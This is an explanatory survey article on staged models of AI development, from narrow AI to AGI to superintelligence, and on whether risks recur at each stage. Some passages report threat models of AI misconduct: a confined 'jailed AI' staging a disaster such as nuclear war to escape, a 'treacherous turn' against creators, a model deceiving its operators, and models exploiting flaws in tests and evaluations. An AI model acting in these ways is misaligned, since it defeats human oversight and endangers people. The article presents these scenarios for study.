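# Staged models of the path from narrow AI to superintelligence, and the problems expected to recur at each stage

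## The three stages and what it means for a problem to recur

Staged models divide the development of artificial intelligence (AI) into successive stages and define each one. The best-known model has three stages. Narrow AI performs well only on one task or a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is a general system far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

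Companies, philosophers and forecasters all use some version of this staged model, and many use it to argue about danger. Some make the recurrence claim, that today's problems with AI will return at each later stage with the same cause but in a harder form. Others make the novelty claim, that a later stage will bring problems with no useful earlier counterpart. The disagreement matters because it affects how much anyone can learn in advance. If problems recur, work on present systems is also practice for handling stronger ones, but if they don't, a good record with weak systems may create false confidence.

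### How much the definitions differ

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is a standard example of narrow AI because it can't do anything else. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude such systems from superintelligence, however well they play. They place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of those tasks because current models already are.

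Their bar for ASI is far higher. The system must reliably outperform an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' effort adds up to hundreds of thousands of person-years. They have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot win by building a superintelligence to do the task.

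In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an older definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. A machine that outthought any living scientist but could not match a whole research field would therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but not by that of Genewein and colleagues. This makes the step up from AGI smaller on Bostrom's definition, regardless of how fast progress is.

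AGI is even harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions used by forecasters and companies.

| Label | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
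| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the core domains of cognition |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the method |
| AI research automation | Do all or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Scientific research automation | Conduct novel research, from hypothesis to experiment, at or above expert level |
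| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

Only some of these rows describe a level of ability, and the last describes an effect on the world. A system could meet one description years before another, so forecasts depend on which one is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

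The difficulty remains when researchers try to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the cognitive approach, adapting psychometric tests to score AI systems in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with severe gaps in long-term memory. Such scores depend on a human standard, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that no such standard exists, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks that "human-level" covers. Even closely related definitions can be confused. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the "Competent" grade in *Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, but that grade refers to the median *skilled* adult, which is a higher standard for tasks such as reading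 an X-ray, which the median radiologist can do and the median person cannot.

As a result, writers place the same systems at different stages. In a company explainer, IBM classes ChatGPT as narrow AI because it does a single task, text-based chat. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, also puts chatbots in the narrow stage in its explainer *Superintelligence*, saying that they lack understanding and have one main job, generating content. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who say that AGI has already arrived.

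The label "narrow" no longer fits language models, because people use text for a very large number of tasks. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Yet they judge current models not general enough to count as AGI, so the three-stage model has no stage for these systems.

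Finer scales do better. *Levels of AGI* grades performance as "Emerging", "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) or "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that this scale rated the general systems of about 2024 "Emerging" and AlphaGo "Virtuoso", with AlphaGo in a separate column for narrow systems. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the split between narrow and general with five degrees of breadth.

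### Where the three steps came from

No one person invented the staged model. Good (1962), a British mathematician, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then a "baby Newton" that people could educate and ask to design a better machine. Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described only the last stage, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person and whose skill at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes that condition, but some later reprints of the passage omit it. The condition is an early statement of the problem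 researchers now call alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

Bostrom's 1998 paper describes two stages, human-level AI and superintelligence. The first leads to the second as AIs help build better AIs, which build better ones in turn. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Popular writing added the lowest stage and the three matching abbreviations. In *The artificial intelligence revolution*, a long article on the blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) described a progression from "ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence) to AGI and then to ASI. The Jubilee Centre's *Thinking Critically About AI* (2017) described the three levels as a frequent part of the discussion. By 2019 the scheme had reached business schools, where Kaplan and Haenlein called the levels "evolutionary stages" in *Siri, Siri, in my hand*. That phrase suggests that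 each stage grows out of the one before it. Good and Bostrom argued for such a link between the upper two stages, but the three definitions alone don't establish one.

### What a stage measures

A model can cut the path into stages by at least four different quantities, and writers often slide from one to another.

Capability is what a system can do when asked, and autonomy is how much it does without anyone asking or checking. *Levels of AGI* has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. A system can easily be high in one and low in the other. A thermostat needs no supervision but can do almost nothing, while a very capable model may only answer questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI itself might excel across many fields, and so meet an economic definition, without the independent pursuit of goals that worries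 safety researchers.

Other models measure the share of AI research that AI performs. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses this in part to separate its upper levels. Systems at its second level can replace people in many tasks, but building them still takes human effort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also treats autonomous AI research as a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. This share matters because it affects how fast everything else develops.

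The remaining quantity is the AI's power over the world, meaning the money, machines, institutions and infrastructure that its outputs move. This power depends on both what the system can do and what people connect it to. Sarma and colleagues capture part of this by distinguishing when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when widespread products use it and when it measurably affects jobs, security or geopolitics. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

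Some definitions combine several of these quantities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the interchangeable use of AGI, superintelligence and Good's "ultraintelligence", then defines ultraintelligence as intelligence that surpasses all human intelligence and can improve its own architecture. Such a definition settles by wording whether great ability and self-improvement arrive together, which ought to be an empirical question.

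### Takeoff, and three pairs of words

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, usually put at days to months, is too short for society to respond. A gradual takeoff takes years or more, with large visible effects before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom described both possibilities in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). A "seed AI" might rewrite itself in ever quicker cycles and reach radical superintelligence within weeks or hours, or the transition might be slower, with several centres of power.

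It is tempting to treat "continuous" as another word for "gradual". Continuous progress follows the earlier trend without a jump, and discontinuous progress breaks from it. Neither word refers to duration. Suppose the growth rate of some ability rises in proportion to the ability itself, so that

dx/dt = kx²,

where x is the level of ability, t is time and k is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the whole infinite series of doublings ends within two years of the start. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The curve has no jump anywhere before that date. In real systems shortages and diminishing returns bend it down long before infinity, as Genewein and colleagues stress, but it can still be very steep when that happens.

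Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better chips multiply the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, investment multiplies spending by about 2.5, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that computing power by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Ten years of this smooth, ordinary exponential growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

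Conversely, a sudden jump in a laboratory could be followed by slow change outside it. Sarma and colleagues cite studies showing that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors lagged by two to four decades. But they warn against assuming the same delay for software, which spreads through the internet almost at once.

Progress can also be predictable without being safe. Over a limited range, researchers can predict quite accurately how a model's test performance improves as they add computing power, but these forecasts don't show whether the model will pursue what its developers intend. Even a smooth curve can be hard to extrapolate. When one force speeds up research and another slows it, the long-run outcome depends on the difference between the two rates. Genewein and colleagues point out that this difference is hard to measure near the start, when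 a warning would be most useful.

### When a later problem is the same problem

A problem at one stage can stand in three relations to a problem at an earlier one.

A problem that recurs at a later stage may have the same cause but more serious consequences. For example, a model under pressure to score well on a test may exploit flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop would put the same pressure on the evaluations that guide how successor models are built.

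A problem that seems to recur at a later stage may share only a name with the earlier one. For example, a bank's decision may be opaque to a customer because the bank keeps its rule private, but Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a machine-learning system is typically opaque even to experts.

A problem may also have no counterpart at an earlier stage. One candidate, which Genewein and colleagues list as an open research question, is how to steer very large groups of AI agents that work at vastly superhuman speed and produce more than people could ever read.

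Deciding between these depends partly on how one describes the case. The agent groups could be described as the old problem of a director who cannot read every document in a large organisation. But at that level of abstraction almost every problem recurs, so the recurrence claim is true but uninformative. A stricter test is to identify what causes the problem at each stage, then check whether a remedy for the earlier cause would still work on the later one. A law that forces the bank to disclose its rule removes the customer's kind of opacity but not the expert's. Directors cope with unread documents by sampling them and by relying on colleagues who work at human speed. The old problem has returned at a larger scale if sampling still catches the important errors among a million agents; otherwise the resemblance is superficial.

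Manipulation shows how a problem can change category from one stage to the next. Müller says attempts to undermine people's rational choice are ancient but may gain a new quality when AI systems have deep knowledge of each individual. As long as an advertiser or a political campaign directs the system, only the means have changed, so rules aimed at whoever directs it still address the cause. Those rules would not address the cause if a system manipulated people to pursue a goal it had picked up in training, because no client would be directing it.

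## Models that assign each stage its own dangers

Some staged models specify what causes the danger at each stage. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the catastrophe. They count only events that would kill everyone or end civilisation, and they conclude that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of power. This detailed form of the novelty claim implies that safety work suited to one level may be useless at another.

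### Narrow, young and mature AI

Turchin and Denkenberger start from a fast takeoff in which one AI begins to improve itself and quickly outgrows all others. They add a middle stage, "young AI", in which the AI is slightly more capable than people and already improves itself, but its owners can still switch it off.

| Stage | Sub-stage | What marks it | Example of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
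| Narrow | Current narrow AI | Plays games or drives cars, cannot improve itself | Accident in critical infrastructure |
| Narrow | Robotic brains | Some language ability, in drones, cars or home robots | Wrong command to a robot army |
| Young | Seed AI | Roughly human-level, starts to improve itself, probably with human help | Robots replace people |
| Young | Treacherous turn | Turns against its creators | AI kills people to gain world domination |
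| Young | Jailed AI | Has turned, but its creators still confine it | AI stages a disaster in order to escape |
| Young | Hidden AI | Loose on the internet, too weak to take over | AI uses human bodies as raw material |
| Mature | Singleton AI | A single AI rules the Earth | AI converts everything into some pointless product |
| Mature | Galactic AI | Spreads through space | Attack by an alien AI |

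The other axis of the classification is the cause of the catastrophe. People can cause one by mistake, on purpose, or by accepting a small chance of disaster for private gain, as when a company owner puts profit ahead of safety. An AI can cause one through a bug or through goals that nobody intended. Other scenarios depend on how the AI relates to people. It may misread human values, or it may faithfully serve people who want to do harm. Sometimes many parties each act sensibly but together produce a disaster, as in an arms race. The last group involves no agent. An advisory system's recommendation may look good but turn out to be fatal, or some other disaster may happen because nobody built the AI that could have stopped it.

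In the row for current narrow AI, the main scenarios result from human actions. An operator's error could lead to an accident in critical infrastructure. A terrorist could use AI to identify the most dangerous viral genomes. A nuclear power could use narrow AI to strengthen its secret service, and so gain a decisive advantage over its rivals without a self-improving system.

The row for jailed AI has a single entry, a danger caused by the AI's own goals. While still confined, the AI might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators release it in the hope of help. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to choose crude methods like this because it has so little time before rivals appear. They guess that about a hundred teams are trying to build AGI and that their successes would be spread evenly over two years. If both guesses are right, a new rival to the first AI would appear roughly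 every seven days.

The row for a singleton covers several causes. A bug could halt the AI and everything it runs. A "paperclip maximizer", an AI with an arbitrary goal, might use people as a source of atoms. If designers told an AI to increase happiness and measure it in smiles, this "smile maximizer" might cover the universe with printed smiles. A hacker might have built the system to do evil, or two AIs might be in a cold war.

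The cause of danger shifts from people to machines at later stages in the table, but the blank cells partly reflect the choice of examples. People could also misuse a human-level system, and Turchin and Denkenberger accept that human-level AI that doesn't improve itself would pose many of the same risks as narrow AI. Their account therefore implies that the main change in risk comes with self-improvement, and AGI could exist for some time without improving itself.

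Their case for fitting safety work to each level is strongest at the lowest level. A computer virus with some narrow AI in it calls for antivirus companies and, at worst, for switching off vulnerable equipment. Alignment would not help, because the virus already does what its author wants. At the next stage, they argue that a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer would behave almost identically at first, since each must survive and gather resources before it can pursue its final goal. Good final goals would then give people little protection early on. This argument depends on a young AI having to fight for survival, which is much less plausible if many AIs develop slowly and in the open. At the highest level, two well-meaning AIs might still go to war, for example if one cared only about humans and the other about all living things.

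Turchin and Denkenberger also estimate that danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains global power. They expect it to fall afterwards because a late breakdown of the ruling AI seems unlikely. They give no calculation for this, and their reason applies to only some of the mature-stage dangers in their table. The paperclip and smile scenarios also belong to that stage, and rare breakdowns don't make them less likely. The estimate could still be defended by arguing that the AI in these scenarios has its goals before it takes power, so the fatal mistake happens before the deaths it causes.

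The dates in the classification are outdated. Turchin and Denkenberger based them mostly on a 2017 survey of AI researchers, putting robotic brains as early as 2024 and even odds of human-level AI at 2061. About a tenth of the researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date moved up to 2047. Turchin and Denkenberger also described language ability arriving in household robots, but it appeared first in chatbots.

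### Capability and autonomy on separate scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) also attaches risks to levels, but it separates what a system can do from how much freedom people give it. Its capability scale grades narrow and general systems in separate columns, with a level zero below "Emerging" for ordinary software such as a calculator.

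In the narrow column, the voice assistant Siri is rated Competent, the chess computer Deep Blue is rated Exceptional (called "Virtuoso" before a 2025 revision), and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman. The only AI systems in the general column are 2023 language models such as ChatGPT, all rated Emerging. A general system earns a grade by reaching that standard on most tasks, so it may be far better at some.

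Morris and colleagues expect the risks below the Expert grade to come mainly from what people do with AI. An Expert AGI would probably cause job losses as it replaced workers in one industry after another. They place most fears about human extinction at the top two grades, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal. They also expect one danger to shrink, because an Expert AGI would make fewer simple mistakes than weaker systems.

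The separate autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide the work. Each level becomes practical once AI is capable enough, and each brings its own risks.

| Autonomy level | Example | Capability at which it becomes likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1. Tool | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
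| 2. Consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads a scientific project with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, decline of belief in human exceptionalism |
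| 5. Agent | Fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A more capable model makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use less. Morris and colleagues give the example of a fully self-driving car. Even when such cars are common, people will still drive manually when learning or taking a driving test, and may take over in weather the sensors can't handle. Similarly, a company with an extremely capable model could offer it only as a consultant that answers questions. The model would be as capable as an autonomous version but have fewer chances to act on a wrong goal without anyone noticing. The risk at a stage defined by capability therefore depends partly on how people deploy the model.

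Those decisions have already given AI systems autonomy sooner than Morris and colleagues expected. They thought full autonomy likely only with Exceptional AGI or better. Yet Genewein and colleagues list an AI system from 2026 that autonomously found flaws in Linux, checked them and drafted patches, at a time when they judged no model general enough to be AGI. Morris and colleagues could answer that their top level of autonomy also assumes that the system does what people intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. But then their table has no row for a system that works alone and lacks those qualities, which is the more worrying case.

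### Models that order the problems

Another approach orders the problems rather than the levels of capability. One version follows an AI system through training, deployment and diffusion into the wider economy. Training may give the system goals that its developers did not intend. If training goes well, deployment gives a reliable tool to people who may want it for weapons, propaganda or surveillance. Even if society prevents misuse, diffusion can do harm if companies and armies hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer follow events, let alone reverse them. Competition adds to the risk at every stage, because a company that spends longer on testing may lose its market to one that doesn't.

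The order is more logical than chronological, because people can misuse a weak system long before anyone builds one that could pursue dangerous goals of its own. Unlike Turchin and Denkenberger's table, it also implies repetition. Every new generation of models goes through training, deployment and diffusion, so the same three kinds of problem recur each time, though not necessarily with the same causes.

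A second version assumes that alignment is solved, so developers can build AI that does the work of most remote employees as instructed. The next problem is coordination, because a race to be first may tempt developers to apply the alignment method badly or skip it. If they all cooperate, the problem becomes the distribution of power. Whoever controls the systems controls most of the world's productive capacity, and could use it to gain military and political dominance. If those in control show restraint, an economic problem remains, because people whose labour nobody needs have no way to bargain. A basic income might support them, but they could do little if the payments stopped, and people in countries without AI companies might never receive any.

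Critics of this sequence reply that a developer with a working alignment method has a strong reason to use it, since a misaligned system would endanger the developer too, and that aligned AI would look after people even if they lost all economic power. The disagreement is largely about what "alignment" means. This account uses it to mean that AI does what its owner intends, so an aligned system can be safe for its owner but dangerous to everyone else. If alignment instead means that AI acts for the good of humanity, most of the later problems disappear, but alignment becomes much harder to achieve because somebody has to decide what that good is.

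To remedy the loss of bargaining power, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, in addition to sharing money. A government can withhold money it has promised, but only the citizen could activate their portion of computing power or lease it to others. This control would replace some of the leverage that workers now have when they refuse to work.

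### Where an uneven system belongs

Capability levels are useful only if people can tell which one a system has reached, and critics focus on whether they can. A late-2026 system might be superhuman in mathematics but unreliable elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues cite two proofs built with AI that illustrate the mathematical ability. One shows that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the other proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The same system might forget what a user taught it last week and make factual mistakes that a careful clerk would catch.

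On the grid of Morris and colleagues, this system is a Superhuman narrow AI in mathematics but may be only Emerging as a general system, because the general rating depends on performance across most tasks. Turchin and Denkenberger would need to know whether it improves itself, which can't be inferred from its mathematical ability. Genewein and colleagues would probably say it is not yet AGI.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues allot ten points to each of ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 57, with all ten points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. If it advanced from solving ordinary calculus problems to solving famous open problems, its score wouldn't change, while perfect memory storage alone would raise it to 67. That is reasonable for a test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult, but it means the score doesn't measure some of the most consequential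 progress.

The grid and the psychometric score measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong, and more evidence about the system would not settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which AI makes a real advance and researchers then discover that they have no shared rule for deciding what it implies about generality. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. They think AGI is still a meaningful term, since "every task at expert level" is a clear standard even for an uneven system, but the unevenness makes the distance to that standard hard to judge.

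Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves open the main questions of which tasks make up generality and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100 percent. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to answer these questions by listing the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and giving a method for testing them against people. Better tests will give a more accurate profile of the mathematical system, but somebody will still have to decide how much its weak subjects should count.

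Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would stop trying to place it. They regard AGI as too vague for policy, and they note that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there will be no clear finish line. They want governments to watch for three specific capabilities instead:

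- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

Under this approach, a system's success in mathematics matters to a government mainly if it comes with a dangerous capability. If a system can design a dangerous virus, the government should act whether or not the system can also drive a car.

This is more practical than waiting for AGI, but narrower. None of the three thresholds would signal mass unemployment or too much power in a few hands. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also don't abandon stages altogether. They keep "superintelligence" as a useful term for systems vastly better than people at virtually everything, and Hendrycks and Schmidt helped write *A Definition of AGI* later the same year. The two positions are compatible because that paper's method measures human-like cognition and is not meant to predict automation or decide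 policy.

### Superintelligence without an AGI stage

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) raises the deeper objection that the middle stage may never be needed. He starts from the premise that progress in AI lets people automate human tasks bit by bit. AI research is made up of human tasks, so people will automate those too. As they do, AI research speeds up, which helps them automate the remaining tasks. The result is recursive self-improvement across a whole system of research tools and laboratories, without any single machine having to rewrite itself.

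Drexler calls the outcome "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, and some develop new services. The collection as a whole has general ability because it can supply new skills on request. A single service could be superintelligent and still limited. For example, a perfect translator might need deep knowledge of law, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another and would have no plans for the wider world.

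If Drexler is right, autonomous AGI agents would appear, if at all, only after superintelligent services, which people could use to keep the agents in check. The main danger would then lie in what people choose to do with AI. Drexler also warns that the services could strengthen bad actors, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build.

Drexler was right to treat the automation of AI research as a gradual process that doesn't require AGI. But developers of the leading systems of 2026 train one general model and apply it to translation, programming and mathematics, rather than building a collection of specialised services, and some of them let the model work alone for long periods. This doesn't refute Drexler's model, because it is partly a recommendation about how to build AI, which developers have not followed. Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that systems built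 as tools would remain tools, because they think such systems could evolve some form of agency.

### Levels as a vocabulary

Defenders of levels reply that critics expect too much of the levels. Morris and colleagues offer theirs as a common language for comparing models and discussing risk, and they based them on the standard scale for self-driving cars. Engineers and regulators can use that scale to discuss what a car does without agreeing on when cars will reach the top level or whether they will pass through every level on the way.

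A shared scale can also help people who define AGI differently agree about a particular system, even if they disagree about what to call it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match the first usage to Emerging AGI and the second to Exceptional AGI.

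Genewein and colleagues defend loose boundaries in another way. They take their bearings from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is a task, V is how well the agent does at it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every task. Intelligence on this measure is a continuum, and AGI and ASI are regions far apart on it. A dispute about exactly where AGI begins therefore matters little to someone who wants to know how AI might get from one region to the other. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, and an average conceals the very unevenness that led to the objection.

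These replies work better as a defence of the labels than of the dangers attached to them. Turchin and Denkenberger forecast an order of events, and Morris and colleagues forecast particular risks at particular grades. A system with uneven abilities can make either forecast wrong. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem when they warn that a model might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A model could likewise be Emerging on most tasks and Exceptional at breaking into computers. A government that waited for a model to be rated Exceptional overall before preparing for cyberattacks would be too late.

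## The argument that present problems return in harder form

Turchin and Denkenberger expect mostly new dangers at each level of AI, while supporters of the recurrence claim expect familiar ones to return. Both sides can draw on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) because it follows AI's ethical problems from narrow systems to superintelligence.

### From a rejected mortgage to superintelligence

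The first case is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it hides applicants' race from the system. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

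Whether anyone can find the cause depends on how the system works. If it uses a decision tree, an auditor can read the rules and may discover that it marks down people who were born or used to live in poor areas. If it uses a complicated neural network, finding the cause may be nearly impossible.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that a machine that takes over a job with social consequences also takes on the duties of the person who did it. Its decisions should be predictable, just as judges follow precedent partly so that people can sign contracts knowing how courts will interpret them. It should resist manipulation, since smugglers will look for a shape that hides a pistol from an airport scanner. Somebody must also answer for its mistakes. An official who overrides a computer is blamed if the decision goes wrong, which gives officials a reason to let the computer decide.

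Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the safety of AGI a "qualitatively different class of problem". The engineers of a nuclear reactor list the things that could go wrong inside it and design for each one. Deep Blue's programmers could not list the right move for every chess position, and the program would never have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion, if it had been limited to moves they could choose themselves. The programmers gave up predicting its individual moves and relied on the prediction that those moves would tend to lead to a win. The equivalent assurance for AGI is that its actions will not harm people, whatever those actions turn out to be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer promising that an aeroplane is safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Since nobody can test such a system in every situation, people would have to verify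 what it is trying to do.

Deep Blue, a narrow system, already acted in ways its makers couldn't foresee, so unpredictability doesn't cleanly separate narrow AI from AGI. The larger change is in how success is judged. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and a panel of judges can at least say which mortgage applicants are equally qualified, but no panel could judge an AGI's actions across thousands of situations, including some that no person has faced.

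Moral status is a clearer example of a new problem. In 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took it as widely agreed that people could copy or delete programs without wronging the programs. A system that could feel pain would matter for its own sake, as a mouse does, and one that also had the self-awareness and reasoning of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a person. In their view, being made of silicon or designed by somebody makes no difference, provided the system's functions and conscious experience are the same.

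Familiar ethics can be extended to a new kind of being, but some questions have no familiar answer. Suppose a court sentences an "upload", a working copy of a human mind on a computer, to four years in prison, and the computer runs a thousand times faster than a brain. The court would have to choose between four calendar years, which would feel like four thousand to the upload, and four years of the upload's own experience, which would pass in about a day and a half.

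With superintelligence, the possible harm grows from one unfair refusal to the loss of humanity's future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also expect a self-improving AI to preserve its original goals, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, so its designers' moral mistakes could last. If the Greek mathematician Archimedes had built a lasting mind with the fixed morality of his time, it would have gone on accepting slavery. Random changes to its values would not have helped, because most would have been foolish. The designers would need an AI that can recognise moral progress they cannot yet see.

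A lending system trained on old decisions already has a modest version of this problem, because it preserves the prejudices of the people who made those decisions. The bank can retrain the system once its customers or a court object, but the designers of a superintelligence might have no later chance to correct it.

### Joining the near term and the long term

In the 2010s many people treated present and future AI problems as rival causes. Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, reported that much of the AI community disliked the attention given to superintelligence. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called this attention "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

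*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the division between near-term and long-term camps is a mistake. Research directions, policies and partnerships begun now could affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about superintelligence should care about them. People who work on present harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. This argument is about influence and does not require the problems to resemble each other. A regulator set up to inspect loan algorithms might end up supervising AGI even if the dangers of AGI had nothing in common with biased lending.

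*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) defines short-term issues as those society already faces, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms, automated surveillance and relatively small-scale job losses. Long-term issues are those that "only arise at all" once AI is far more capable, or that occur "to a much greater extent" then. The definition therefore covers both new problems and present problems that recur on a larger scale. Brundage did not need to choose between the two views, because the guide was career advice and both kinds of issue needed people. Brundage thought work on narrow AI might provide useful experience, and that some of the same policy tools might apply later, but expected direct work on advanced AI to be more valuable.

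Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that such definitions combine several different questions. Brundage defines the short term by when a problem arises and the long term by how capable the AI is. They separate four dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far in the future its effects lie
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

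Dividing concerns about AI into a near-term camp and a long-term camp hides concerns that combine the two. Today's systems could have effects that last for generations, for example by changing what people expect to keep private. That problem would continue from the present rather than return at a later stage. The division also leads people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey showing that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against Bostrom's warning about it, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

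Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) covers the period in between. Its "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period that should matter to both camps. The hypothesis is likely to hold if today's techniques and social problems persist until people build human-level AI. If they don't, the middle years may be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest one camp and too unimportant to interest the other.

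Baum finds the best support for the argument in institutions, which can last a very long time. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are still the powers that won the Second World War. The evidence is weaker for cooperation between developers, since treaties are hard to agree and software is hard to restrict. For companies, the argument depends largely on whether research towards AGI makes money along the way, because profits would give them a reason to resist regulation. Companies now sell general models that they regard as steps towards AGI, so the link between AGI research and income is much stronger than it was in 2020.

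Baum's military example shows that part of a problem can shrink while the rest grows. In 2020, autonomous weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Better AI might be able to, which would weaken one objection to these weapons, but the same improvement could intensify an arms race that continues up to AGI.

People can cooperate on AI policy without agreeing on whether present problems will return in harder form. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, people focused on present harms could back independent audits to catch biased lending, while people focused on future risks could back them to prepare for superintelligence. Their agreement would not be evidence that the two problems have the same cause.

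### Why the same failure would become harder to handle

Better technology often makes problems easier, so the claim that present problems will return in harder form needs an explanation. These writers give one in four steps.

The same failure does more harm as people use AI for more important tasks. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the University of Cambridge, gives the example of critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill large numbers of people. A fault that once affected one bank's customers might then affect a country's electricity supply.

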